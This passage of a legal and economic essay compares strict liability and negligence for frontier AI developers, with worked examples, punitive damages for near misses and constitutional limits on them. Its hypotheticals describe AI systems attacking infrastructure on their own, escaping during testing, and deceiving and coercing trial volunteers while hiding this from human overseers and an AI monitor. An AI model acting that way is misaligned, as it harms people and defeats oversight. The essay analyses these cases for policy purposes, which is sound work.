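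A plaintiff's injury must also come from the danger that made the activity abnormally dangerous. Weil argues that if courts accept that advanced AI poses a significant risk of human extinction, they should classify training and deploying it as abnormally dangerous. Nobody could sue after an extinction, so any case would concern a smaller injury. An attack that a model carried out against its developer's wishes might be close enough to the feared catastrophe to qualify, but a wrong medical diagnosis from the same model probably would not be, for much the same reason that Foster could not recover for his mink.

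### One category for many activities

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, objects to strict liability for all AI because some uses, such as demolition robots, are far more dangerous than others, such as treadmills that use AI. He argues that negligence and products liability have a long record of dealing with new technologies, and that legislatures should write specific laws for activities that could cause a catastrophe. He also thinks no current theory of tort law could justify a separate strict regime for AI. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, propose applying a mixture of negligence, products liability, strict liability and legislation, depending on the use and the type of harm.

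Henderson's treadmill objection does not apply to Weil, Henson or Porcaro, since none of them wants strict liability for everything that contains AI. Henson says it should apply only to some AI tools, and only to injuries to people, land or personal property. But the objection is harder to answer for frontier models, because a single model can do thousands of different jobs.

In one of Ramakrishnan's two examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet and empty it. In the other, a model makes sending e-mail much faster, and a criminal uses it to spread malicious software to more computers. Both models helped to cause the harm, so a completely general rule of strict liability would make their developers liable. Ramakrishnan thinks virtually all courts would reject that result. He is probably right, because the models did only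 what a good teacher or an ordinary e-mail program does.

### Strict liability for named dangerous capabilities

A narrower rule would make developers strictly liable only for harm from capabilities that are themselves abnormally dangerous. It would cover the ability to design new pathogens without human help, for example, but not the ability to send e-mail quickly. Ramakrishnan discusses this compromise as a possible answer to his examples and associates it with Weil and Henson. He points out that negligence would still have to govern most AI injuries, because ordinary capabilities can also do harm. He also argues that the compromise does not solve the problems of common use and of sellers, at least in court.

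Ramakrishnan's more original objection is that the boundary of abnormally dangerous activity is hard to draw. A model might be able to carry out a long attack on critical infrastructure by itself, killing thousands of people or causing billions of dollars in damage. Even if that capability is abnormally dangerous, he sees no natural line dividing it from the ability to find security flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. These capabilities differ in how much serious harm one would expect from them, and a jury in a negligence case already considers that when it decides how much caution a release required.

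In the water company's case, the rule would clearly apply if a criminal told a model to destroy the pumps and the model planned and carried out the attack, and clearly not if the model had only taught the criminal to program. But if the model found a flaw in the pumps' control software and the criminal wrote the worm himself, the parties would argue about whether finding that flaw required a dangerous capability. The water company would no longer have to prove carelessness, but it would have to prove exactly what the model had contributed, which would be hardest with an open-weight model.

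Ramakrishnan's objection is not decisive, because many legal rules draw lines across differences of degree, and section 520 itself requires courts to consider whether a risk is "high". Legislators have also started to define the relevant harms. California's law on frontier AI, which requires developers to publish their safety plans, covers a model that conducts a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A liability statute could borrow that definition, but mistakes about the boundary would probably cost developers more than under California's disclosure law, which does not make them pay for a catastrophe.

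Ramakrishnan also argues that the case for strict liability largely disappears when there is a strong justification for releasing a dangerous model. For example, if many models can already hack, another open-weight release might help defenders more than attackers, though he acknowledges that nobody yet knows how AI will affect that balance. But a good reason for an activity does not normally rule out strict liability. A contractor still pays for damage to a homeowner's roof even if the road was well worth building. Ramakrishnan's best answer is that AI developers are not paid for many of the benefits they create, so how far the comparison with the contractor holds depends on the size of those benefits.

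The compromise works best when a model carries out a serious attack on its own, either during internal use or while running on the developer's service. No one then has to determine how much the model contributed to a human's plan, and the developer was running the model at the time. The compromise works less well for open-weight models and for capabilities that assist human attackers, which are two of the main reasons people worry about misuse.

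### What a court could do and what a legislature could declare

Weil accepts that strict liability is not the likely result of "a mechanical application of existing doctrine", and that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be a substantial innovation. But he rejected a critic's suggestion that he therefore thought AI very unlikely to qualify. He wants courts to extend the category of abnormally dangerous activities to advanced AI because he believes the reasons behind the category apply to it.

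State courts have the power to classify frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous, since they created that category. Van der Merwe and colleagues say that frontier AI could conceivably qualify if models become able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, because few companies develop such systems and the risks might be unusually large. A claim would be most promising if a model escaped during training or internal testing and caused physical damage, despite precautions that other developers regarded as good. A court could accept that claim without deciding anything about chatbots or open weights. Its ruling would bind only the courts of its own state, and the developer would learn that it was strictly liable only after the damage had occurred. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil suggests that legislatures consider acting in advance so that developers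 know what to expect.

A legislature can impose strict liability without showing that AI resembles blasting. Ramakrishnan agrees that the rules on sellers and common use are obstacles only for courts, although he thinks strict liability would be a bad policy for legislatures too. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, declares the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous. Porcaro thinks state legislatures could act without waiting for Congress, because tort law is mostly state law. Legislators could also explicitly apply strict liability to open-weight release, or extend it to stolen data as well as physical damage. They could limit it to attacks that cause more than a fixed number of deaths or a fixed sum in losses, a threshold that a judge would find difficult to derive from precedent.

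## What economic models predict about care and innovation

Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), the standard economic comparison of the two rules, examines how each affects how carefully people do something risky (their care level) and how much of it they do (their activity level). Shavell calls an outcome efficient if it maximises the benefits of people's activities minus the costs of accidents and precautions. He leaves out legal costs and fairness, and assumes that people care only about average outcomes. His predictions also depend on the injurer being able to pay, so this section assumes for now that a developer can pay any judgment.

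### Care and activity

Shavell begins with accidents that only the injurer can prevent, and his main example is a driver who might hit a pedestrian. Economists measure the danger by its expected harm, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 3 percent chance of a $100,000 injury is an expected harm of $3,000. Under negligence, courts ask roughly whether a precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Lawyers call this the Hand formula, after the judge who stated it in 1947. Drivers have good reason to take every such precaution, because a driver who does so owes nothing for the accidents that still happen.

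But under negligence, a careful driver has no reason to consider those remaining accidents when deciding whether to go out. In an example from Shavell's 2018 article, a trip requires $50 worth of care and still causes $70 of expected harm. Under negligence, the driver goes whenever the trip is worth more than $50 to him. Under strict liability he also pays for the harm, so he goes only if the trip is worth more than its full cost of $120. He takes the same precautions under either rule, because each one saves him more in damages than it costs. Both rules can therefore produce efficient care, but only strict liability also corrects the activity level.

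For a business, the correction comes through prices. Strictly liable taxi firms raise their fares to cover injuries to pedestrians, so people take fewer rides. A strictly liable developer would likewise charge more for its model, and customers would give up the uses they valued least.

The result is weaker when victims can also prevent accidents. If drivers pay for every injury, pedestrians who cross the road carefully have no financial reason to walk less. Shavell proved that no rule based on the loss and the two sides' care can give both the right incentive. Each would have to bear the whole loss, which is impossible because any damages the driver pays go to the pedestrian. The choice of rule then depends on whose activity it is more important to limit.

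In 2018 Shavell argued that the injurer's care usually matters more than the victim's, partly because victims already have strong reasons to avoid being hurt. He made an exception for risks that fall mainly on property, which could matter for cyberattacks. A water company that expects a developer to pay for pumps burnt out in an attack has less reason to keep the pump controls off the internet. A court could reduce the company's damages for obvious carelessness, but it might not notice smaller lapses.

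The case for strict liability is also weaker when the victims are the seller's own customers. If customers know how dangerous each seller's product is, they will pay less for the dangerous ones, and sellers will take care even without liability. Weil (2025) similarly argues in *The Case for AI Liability* that AI users who have a bad experience can switch to a competitor, although they may not always notice the harm or find switching easy. If an AI agent steals a stranger's identity, the stranger has no such leverage over the agent's developer.

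### One release under each rule

Suppose a developer would earn $30 million by releasing a model. The expected harm to strangers is $50 million, but safeguards costing $15 million would reduce it to $20 million. Assume that under negligence a court looks only at whether the developer installed the safeguards, and that a careless developer pays for all the harm. The results, in millions of dollars, are:

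| Decision | Developer's gain under negligence | Developer's gain under strict liability | Gain to everyone together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Do not release | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Release without safeguards | −20 | −20 | −20 |
| Release with safeguards | +15 | −5 | −5 |

Under negligence, the developer installs the safeguards because they cost $15 million and prevent $30 million of harm. It then releases the model, makes $15 million after paying for the safeguards, and leaves strangers with $20 million in losses. Under strict liability, it would have to pay for those losses too and would lose $5 million, so it does not release the model. Not releasing is the better result, because strangers would lose more from the release than the developer would gain.

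Now suppose the release would also bring $10 million of benefits to people who do not pay for it. A release with safeguards would then produce a net gain of $5 million for society as a whole. Under negligence, the developer still releases the model, which is now the better outcome. Under strict liability, the developer receives none of the extra $10 million, so it still expects to lose $5 million and withholds the model.

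On these figures, strict liability gives the better result if the benefits the developer isn't paid for are worth less than $5 million, and negligence does if they are worth more. The developer's accounts would not show the value of those benefits.

Shavell accepts that neither rule is ideal in this situation. He imagines a blasting firm that causes $5,000 of harm on each job and brings $1,000 of benefits to outsiders, perhaps by employing people who would otherwise commit crimes. Ideally the firm would pay the difference, $4,000 a job. Strict liability makes it pay $5,000, and negligence makes it pay nothing. He proposes combining strict liability with a subsidy of $1,000 per job. With a $10 million subsidy, the strictly liable developer would likewise gain $5 million instead of losing $5 million, and would release the model.

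### Benefits that earn the developer nothing

Ramakrishnan thinks the benefits that developers create but aren't paid for are a strong reason to keep negligence. He cites legal scholar Keith Hylton's *A Positive Theory of Strict Liability* (2008), which treats such benefits as important to the choice between negligence and strict liability. Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes, even though the developer receives only part of the benefit. Ramakrishnan expects the unpaid benefits to be especially large for frontier models, which, like computers and the internet, have many uses.

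In his example, a programming tutor's student robs a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer collects subscriptions, but some of the value of better programmers goes to people who use those programmers' software and never pay the developer. Under general strict liability, the developer would still have to pay for thefts by the occasional student who turned to crime.

Ramakrishnan's medical example is a chatbot that helps doctors with diagnosis. It suggests a plausible but wrong diagnosis, and the patient dies as a result. He argues that if the developer had to pay for every such death regardless of fault, it might not offer the service, or might make the model far too reluctant to answer. He is more willing to dispense with proof of fault if the chatbot invents medical facts, because such an obvious malfunction is itself good evidence of carelessness.

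These examples do not show that developers go unpaid for most of the benefits. A hospital that gets better diagnoses from a chatbot should be willing to pay more for it, and the developer could use the higher price to cover damages. The argument is stronger for services that are free or cheap. It is also stronger where competition keeps prices well below what the service is worth, because a developer then cannot easily pass on its liability costs.

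In *Powell v. Fall* (1880), an English court reasoned that if a dangerous machine does not earn enough to pay for its damage, the public is better off without it. Ramakrishnan replies that this holds only if the machine's earnings reflect its full benefit. As a counterexample, he argues that liability has probably driven some vaccines from the market even though they did far more good than harm. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* observes that American innovation often happens where liability is limited, as with COVID vaccines, rocket launches and mobile-phone towers. This does not show that the limits caused the innovation, since legislators may protect technologies that already look promising.

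Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, prefers Shavell's solution. He regards excusing developers from liability for part of the harm as a poorly targeted subsidy, and suggests using grants, tax credits and prizes to reward the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders. He notes that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such programmes. The worked example supports his objection, because negligence relieves the developer of liability for $20 million in harm whether the benefits it is not paid for are worth $10 million or nothing. The relief would be larger if the model were more dangerous. Weil accepts that such relief could make sense if liability reduced benefits by more than it reduced harm and the government had no more precise way to reward those benefits.

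Ramakrishnan doubts that the government could calculate the right subsidy. This would be hard even for cars, and frontier models have far more uses, many of them unpredictable. His more interesting objection is that even a generous subsidy would not change how a developer treats particular requests. Suppose that answering a certain kind of question about medicine doses would earn the developer $1 million, bring $4 million of benefits to people who do not pay, and cause $3 million of harm despite reasonable care. Answering would produce a net benefit of $2 million, but a strictly liable developer would lose $2 million by doing so and would therefore train the model to refuse. If the government paid the subsidy for releasing the model, the developer would collect it whether or not the model answered these questions.

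To change that decision, the government would have to pay for answers to those particular questions. Ramakrishnan thinks that legislators are unlikely to enact such a detailed scheme and that running it would take great expertise. He concludes that courts should not impose strict liability on activities with large unpaid benefits while no such scheme exists.

His objection exposes a gap in the subsidy proposal. A subsidy for medical services as a whole would encourage developers to offer them, but developers would still have a reason to refuse the riskiest questions. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that negligence has a milder version of the same problem, because juries make mistakes and even a successful defence is expensive. He would have judges dismiss more weak claims early.

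### Whether releasing a model is a question of care

The worked example assumed that a court would look only at the safeguards. If a jury could also find the release itself careless, negligence would lead to the right decision in both versions, without a subsidy. In the first version, the jury would see that a release with safeguards brought the developer $15 million and cost strangers $20 million. It would find the release unreasonable, and a developer who foresaw this would not go ahead. In the second version, a jury that counted the extra $10 million would find the release reasonable.

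The economic argument therefore depends heavily on whether courts will question only a developer's safety practices, as Weil expects, or also its decision to release a model. Shavell explained in 1980 that courts tend not to rule on activity levels because a judge would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, or how much an industry ought to produce, and would rarely have the information to do so.

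Ramakrishnan answers that a release does not have to count as an activity-level choice. One could describe a dangerous release as releasing too much or as carelessness in deciding what to release, and he finds the second description more natural. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors consider what a reasonably careful person would have done, without distinguishing care from activity. He also cites the English case *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which Lord Reid said that people should not play cricket at all on a ground where it creates a substantial risk.

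He accepts that courts will not second-guess every decision. Few judges would let a jury punish a truck driver for taking a longer route because it was prettier, even though the extra miles put pedestrians at risk. He attributes this to social norms that tolerate ordinary driving, and he sees no comparable norm that excuses releasing a dangerous AI model.

Ramakrishnan is persuasive about a single decision to release a model, but less so about how widely it is then used. A jury might decide that a developer should have held a model back, although a judge might keep that question from the jury on policy grounds. But a jury could hardly decide that the developer should have served 40 million users instead of 50 million, or run fewer copies of the model for its own research. Strict liability gives the developer a reason to consider the harm from each additional user or copy.

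Juries would also have to judge the unpaid benefits that Ramakrishnan thinks a subsidy agency could not measure. According to *The Domain of Torts*, courts already use the Hand formula to weigh a harmful activity's public benefit against its expected harm. But a jury does this after an accident, when the injured person is in the courtroom and most of the people who benefited are not.

### Precautions that courts do not know about

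Shavell's simplest case assumes that courts can identify every worthwhile precaution, an assumption he relaxed in 2018. A construction firm might know that its old crane is unsafe, while an injured passer-by could not prove that the firm needed a new one. The firm may keep the crane under negligence, but under strict liability it replaces the crane if that costs less than the accidents it would prevent. A court applying strict liability needs to know only what harm occurred. Negligence can also produce too much care, because a firm that fears a mistaken verdict may take precautions that are not worth their cost.

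The same reasoning applies to precautions that nobody has invented yet. Shavell pointed out that firms will spend too little on safety research under a negligence rule if courts do not consider that spending. Weil thinks this is especially important for AI, because nobody knows how to make highly capable systems reliably safe. He expects courts applying a negligence rule to enforce only well-established practices, whereas a strictly liable developer would gain from discovering better ones.

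In the earlier example of a release with no unpaid benefits, suppose that $6 million of research would reduce the remaining harm from $20 million to $6 million. A strictly liable developer would pay for the research because it could then release the model at a profit of $3 million. Under negligence, if courts look only at the established safeguards, the same research would reduce the developer's profit from $15 million to $9 million without saving it any damages. Strict liability would thus delay the release but lead the developer to fund the research that made it worthwhile.

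If juries can find a release itself careless, as Ramakrishnan believes, negligence would encourage this research too, because the developer would need to reduce the harm before it could safely call the release reasonable. Neither rule fully rewards a discovery that competitors can copy, since the developer pays for the research and competitors share the benefit. Weil accepts this and would add prizes and public funding for safety research.

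### Testing and keeping records

A developer that must pay for harm should want to know what its model can do, but testing the model can create evidence for people who later sue. Wendy Wagner's *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), which Ramakrishnan cites, examined this problem in the chemical industry. Victims of a toxic substance must prove that it caused their illness, so a manufacturer that never studies the substance makes their case harder. A study can also show that the manufacturer knew of the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages.

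Ramakrishnan fears that frontier developers will face the same temptation. Regulators can demand tests or recalls from makers of drugs, chemicals and cars, but he finds no comparable regime for AI in the United States. Strict liability would not remove the temptation, because punitive damages would remain available. It would also make proof of causation more valuable to plaintiffs, who would need little else to win. Under negligence, a developer can at least use its tests to show that it was careful.

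How much this matters depends on what victims could prove without the developer's records. Suppose that testing would let a strictly liable developer reduce expected harm from $20 million to $12 million, but would raise the share of that harm that victims could trace to the model from 30 percent to 90 percent. The developer would expect to pay $6 million without testing and $10.8 million with it, so it has a financial reason not to test. If victims could trace 80 percent of the harm even without the tests, skipping them would cost the developer $16 million, and testing would be the better choice. Strict liability is therefore most likely to discourage testing where an injury is hard to trace, as it often would be after an attack with an open-weight model.

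Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira describe another advantage of negligence in *An Information-Production Theory of Liability Rules* (2022). A plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to find out what the company knew, which precautions it considered and why it rejected them. A lawsuit can reveal this to customers and regulators, and Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that harm to a company's reputation can deter it more than the damages it pays. Strict liability gives plaintiffs less reason to investigate. It may also lead to more settlements, as Shavell expects, and a case that settles early reveals less.

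Ramakrishnan thinks this advantage is real but limited. Plaintiffs would still look for misconduct to increase their damages, and the first suits over chatbots already include detailed allegations of rushed safety testing. He also objects to making an injured person with a strong claim do extra work so that the public can learn more. Since neither rule reliably rewards developers for investigating their own models, he wants government bodies or neutral outside experts to have the power to check that developers do so.

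## Harms larger than a developer can pay for

Strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes only if the developer has the money. Economists call an injurer judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages, even if it could pay some of them. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) found that limited assets lead injurers to take too little care, and that this problem is worse under strict liability than under negligence.

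### Why limited assets weaken strict liability

A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses the same amount as if he had caused only $30,000. Shavell gives the example of an electricity company with $100 million in assets that is considering building a nuclear plant. An accident could cause billions of dollars of harm, but the company can lose only $100 million. It may therefore build a plant that is not worth the danger, and then spend too little on making it safe.

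Under strict liability, safety spending makes the company less likely to have to pay, but each prevented accident saves it at most $100 million. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if the accident happens, so care is worth more to it. Shavell proved that injurers therefore need fewer assets to take efficient care under negligence than under strict liability. Injurers with very few assets take the same inadequate care under both rules.

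Ramakrishnan applies this argument to AI. In his example, a model could cause a catastrophe costing $200 billion, and its developer has assets of $5 billion. The developer can choose between three safety regimes. His figures lead to these results, in millions of dollars:

| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Chance of catastrophe | Expected cost to society | Expected cost to a strictly liable developer |
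|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,010 | 60 |
| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,050 | 75 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 400 | 205 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society because it minimizes the cost of the regime plus the expected harm from a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer picks the basic regime because it bears the cost of whichever regime it chooses but would lose only $5 billion if the catastrophe happened.

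A developer with more to lose would choose differently. Moving from the basic to the advanced regime costs $40 million and lowers the chance of catastrophe by half a percentage point, so it saves the developer money only if it has more than $8 billion at stake (0.5% of $8 billion is $40 million). The comprehensive regime costs another $150 million and lowers the chance by a further 0.4 points, which raises the threshold to $37.5 billion. A larger catastrophe would not change these thresholds, because the developer cannot lose more than it has.

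### How much negligence would improve matters

If courts apply negligence, require the advanced regime and never make mistakes, the developer with $5 billion can install that regime for $50 million and owe nothing, or keep the basic regime at an expected cost of $60 million. The advanced regime is cheaper, so the developer installs it. The assets above which a developer makes this choice have fallen from $8 billion to $4 billion.

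But if courts require the comprehensive regime, the developer would have to spend $200 million to escape liability. It would rather stay with the basic regime and expect to lose $60 million. Only a developer with more than $30 billion at stake would comply. Ramakrishnan says that negligence gives the developer in his example a significant incentive to adopt either of the two better regimes, but on his figures that incentive is large enough only for the advanced one. Moving from the basic to the comprehensive regime would cost $190 million and save at most $50 million in expected damages, so courts would get more safety from this developer by requiring only the advanced regime.

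Ramakrishnan also argues that when so much is at stake, even a modest improvement in the odds of escaping liability is a significant incentive. Whether that is true depends on how much the developer has to lose. A developer with $5 billion at stake would choose the advanced regime only if it expected at least a 60 percent chance that a jury would find it careful. The chance may be lower than that when jurors have just heard about a $200 billion disaster.

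Negligence also loses its advantage if courts are strict about causation. Half of the catastrophes that would happen under the basic regime would also happen under the advanced one. If courts could identify those cases and excused the developer from liability for them, the thresholds would return to $8 billion and $37.5 billion, the same as under strict liability. Ramakrishnan's view that courts loosen the proof of causation for deserving plaintiffs therefore matters here too, because this leniency increases the damages a careless developer can expect to pay.

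Economists disagree about Shavell's ranking of the two rules. In *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan (2005) compare injurers who cannot pay with injurers whom victims never sue. They argue, contrary to the earlier literature, that negligence may produce less care than strict liability.

The effect of limited assets also depends largely on the kind of precaution available (Dari Mattiacci 2003). Ramakrishnan's three regimes make a catastrophe less likely, which benefits even a strictly liable developer. In another of his examples, a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, but a disaster would cause $5 trillion of damage under the more profitable release and $1 trillion under the other. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, since either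 disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful.

Ramakrishnan thinks this would affect arguments inside the company. Under negligence, a developer's chief lawyer can tell executives that good testing and safeguards offer some protection against bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan says the lawyer has no such argument under strict liability. His claim is true of precautions that only make a disaster smaller, but goes too far for those that make one less likely. Even the strictly liable developer with $5 billion has a reason to buy the basic regime.

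Neither rule gives this developer the right incentive when it decides whether to release the model. Under strict liability, with the basic regime, it expects to pay $50 million towards $2 billion of expected harm, so it would release a model that earned slightly more than $60 million. Under negligence, if courts require the advanced regime, it would release a model that earned slightly more than $50 million, even though $1 billion of expected harm remained. Strict liability is supposed to make developers count the harm that remains after they take care, but here the developer counts only 2.5 percent of it.

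### What a developer has to lose

The largest developers have far more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan cites a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that big American technology companies would spend more than $700 billion on AI that year. Companies that can spend on this scale, such as Google and Meta, are well above the $37.5 billion threshold. Investors have valued OpenAI and Anthropic at hundreds of billions of dollars each. If a developer could lose that much, it would choose the comprehensive regime even under strict liability. Ramakrishnan's figures therefore fit a smaller developer better than the current leaders.

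The leading developers could still take too little care to prevent larger catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion of harm, and spending another $500 million on precautions would eliminate the remaining 0.1 percent chance of it. The precautions would prevent $1 billion of expected harm, so they are worth the money. But a developer with $300 billion to lose would reduce its own expected losses by only $300 million, so strict liability would not give it enough incentive to spend the $500 million.

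A company's valuation is also a poor measure of what a court could take from it. Much of an AI developer's value comes from profits that investors expect it to earn later. After a catastrophe, customers might leave and governments might shut down its models, so the company could be worth little by the time the victims won their case. Lenders with a claim on its data centres might be paid before the victims. A developer that belongs to a larger group might also be a separate company with few assets of its own.

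Deterrence depends on what the developer would lose, which can be more than victims would collect. Shareholders who expect a catastrophe to destroy the company's value have a reason to prevent it, even if the victims would receive nothing. But if customers and regulators would ruin the company anyway, the threat of a lawsuit adds little deterrence. The company's valuation can therefore overstate the effect of liability even when it correctly measures what the owners would lose.

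Legislatures can put more money at stake by requiring firms to carry insurance or to hold a minimum level of assets, an option Shavell (2005) examined further. Shavell objects that an asset requirement excludes some firms that should be allowed to operate. A chemical plant that might cause $2 million of harm, but whose expected harm is only $100,000, may be worth running even if its owner does not have $2 million. Legislatures can also spread losses across the industry or make parent companies liable, which helps if the parent has money and can control the subsidiary. Safety regulation can compel precautions without relying on the firm's assets, but a firm that complies still has no reason to consider the remaining harm when deciding how much of the activity to carry out.

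### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil agrees that compensatory damages cannot deter a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer. He proposes charging the developer for that risk earlier, when its model causes a smaller injury in a way that could easily have been much worse. The court would add punitive damages equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe that did not happen.

In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. When the system struggles to find volunteers, it recruits people through deception and coercion, and hides this from its human overseers and from another AI system that monitors it. The drug injures 100 participants, causing each $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm was $2 billion, so each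 participant receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

The same approach would work well for Ramakrishnan's developer if a near miss were certain to occur and the court estimated the risk correctly. The developer would pay punitive damages of $2 billion with the basic regime, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. It could afford any of these, and would choose the comprehensive regime. It would still do so if the chance of a near miss were 20 percent, but at 10 percent it would choose the advanced one.

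A court could correct for this by awarding more when near misses are rare. If only one dangerous release in ten leads to a lawsuit, the award in Weil's example would have to be $20 billion instead of $2 billion. But many developers could not pay that much, so the judgment-proof problem would return.

The money would also go to people who had suffered much smaller losses. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* considers diverting part of it to an AI safety fund. This would not weaken deterrence as long as victims still had enough reason to sue, because the developer would pay the same amount.

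### Malice and the limits on punitive damages

Weil accepts that plaintiffs could rarely prove an AI developer acted with the malice or recklessness that punitive damages require. He argues that compensatory damages can deter too little even when nobody was reckless, so he wants to remove this requirement and make punitive damages available under negligence and strict liability too.

Weil does not expect courts to agree. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he says that the economists Polinsky and Shavell made a similar argument for basing punitive damages on deterrence, and that courts did not follow it. Many lawyers also see punitive damages as a way to express disapproval, which makes less sense if the defendant did nothing wrong. State legislatures could drop the malice requirement.

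They could not remove the constitutional limits so easily. In *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle claims against a driver for the $50,000 limit of his policy and had assured him that his assets were safe. After he lost at trial, it told him to put his house up for sale. The Utah courts awarded the driver and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the punitive award was unconstitutional. It declined to set a fixed maximum, but said that few punitive awards much above a single-digit multiple of compensation would be valid, and that when compensation is substantial, the limit might be the same amount as the compensation.

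Weil's punitive award is 200 times the compensation of $10 million. An award of nine times the compensation would be $90 million, less than 5 percent of the expected harm he wants the developer to pay for, and an award equal to the compensation would be $10 million. The Utah court had also reasoned that the insurer would be punished in only one in 50,000 cases. Economists often justify punitive damages by the low chance of punishment, but the U.S. Supreme Court replied that this had little to do with the harm the couple had suffered.

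An earlier U.S. Supreme Court decision, *TXO Production Corp. v. Alliance Resources Corp.* (1993), seems more helpful to Weil. An oil and gas company had made a worthless claim to drilling rights to reduce the royalties it owed. The Court upheld punitive damages of $10 million, although the actual damages were only $19,000. Three justices compared the award with the millions that the scheme might have cost its victims. They quoted a state court's example of a man who fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses. A jury could still make him pay thousands of dollars, because he might easily have killed someone.

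That example is close to Weil's idea of a near miss, but the U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) limits its use. A jury had awarded a smoker's widow about $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, and that the potential harm that counts is harm to the plaintiff. A risk to the public can show how badly the defendant behaved, but the jury cannot include strangers' injuries in the award.

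Nearly all the harm in Weil's catastrophe would fall on people outside the case. Even if it would have killed all 100 trial participants, and each life were worth $10 million, a 0.2 percent chance of those deaths is an expected harm of only $2 million. Weil suggests that a statute could meet one of the Supreme Court's concerns by warning developers in advance what they might have to pay. Courts also compare punitive awards with the civil penalties for similar conduct, so a statute that set large penalties for near misses might help. But neither step would remove the objection to punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case. Under current precedent, a $2 billion award on Weil's facts would probably not survive an appeal.

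### Estimating a catastrophe that did not happen

The award also depends heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. If the jury put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 percent instead of 0.2 percent, the developer would owe $200 million, and at 2 percent it would owe $20 billion. Experts disagree by at least this much about the dangers of AI, and no jury can check its estimate against a record of past catastrophes.

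Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury has an advantage over a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. Experts for each side would testify about what the developer should have believed when it released the model. He thinks it is acceptable for individual juries to be wrong as long as juries are right on average.

Even if jury awards are correct on average, a developer with limited assets can expect to pay too little, because it cannot pay the largest awards in full. Suppose the correct award is $2 billion, but nine juries in ten would award nothing and the tenth would award $20 billion. The average award is still $2 billion, but a developer with $5 billion could pay only that much of the $20 billion award, so its expected payment is $500 million.

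A formula could make awards more predictable. The economist Robin Hanson proposed raising punitive damages with the number of listed danger signs an AI system had shown. Weil objects in the interview that the formula is fairly arbitrary and that many of the signs are matters of degree. He prefers a formula based on the risk itself, but admits that its inputs would be hard to estimate.

### If there is no warning, or only small failures disappear

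Weil's remedy also depends on a near miss that somebody can take to court. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, worries that a very capable system might either behave well or do serious damage without getting caught. Weil answers that some systems may pursue short-term goals regardless of whether they are caught later, and that others may attempt something ambitious and fail. He adds that a near miss doesn't have to happen, because developers will be careful if they expect one to be likely enough. But he accepts that if developers can be confident a certain kind of catastrophe will come without warning, his remedy will not deter it.

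Some warning incidents, like the breaches Porcaro describes, would also injure nobody seriously enough to prompt a lawsuit. A jury might regard such an incident as evidence of a serious risk, but a plaintiff would have little actual harm to base a claim on, and a large punitive award would be an even more extreme multiple of that harm.

Developers might also prevent the failures that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe less likely. The company running the clinical trial could have a person confirm every volunteer's consent, which would prevent the injuries in Weil's example but wouldn't make the system less willing to deceive its overseers. Weil would therefore make punitive damages depend on how much the measures that prevent the smaller harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. Developers would then gain more from fixing the underlying problem, but juries would have to estimate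 another difficult quantity.

### When no court can collect

Courts could not make a developer pay for some harms even if it had unlimited money. Human extinction is the extreme case, but a lesser disaster might leave no working courts. Weil also describes a harm that courts could not trace to the right company. If Meta published a model's weights and Chinese developers learned from them, OpenAI might feel pressure to move faster and release something dangerous. The victims could not plausibly hold Meta liable for the harm.

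Weil gives the example of a release with a 50 percent chance of earning the developer $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. At $10 million a life, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected harm is $80 billion, which exceeds the expected profit of $50 billion. But a developer with $500 billion at stake would count only $500,000 of that harm, even if its owners expected to lose everything. Neither negligence nor strict liability would increase that amount, because nobody would be left to bring a claim. If no near miss came first, only measures that act before the release, such as safety regulation, could stop the developer.

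## How Superfund liability has worked since 1980

Congress faced a version of the judgment-proof problem in 1980. Factories and waste haulers had left toxic waste in the ground across the United States, most notoriously at Love Canal in New York, and some of those responsible had disappeared or could not pay to remove it. Moffa (2023) notes in *From Comprehensive Liability to Climate Liability* that tort suits over land contaminated by hazardous waste were rare at the time.

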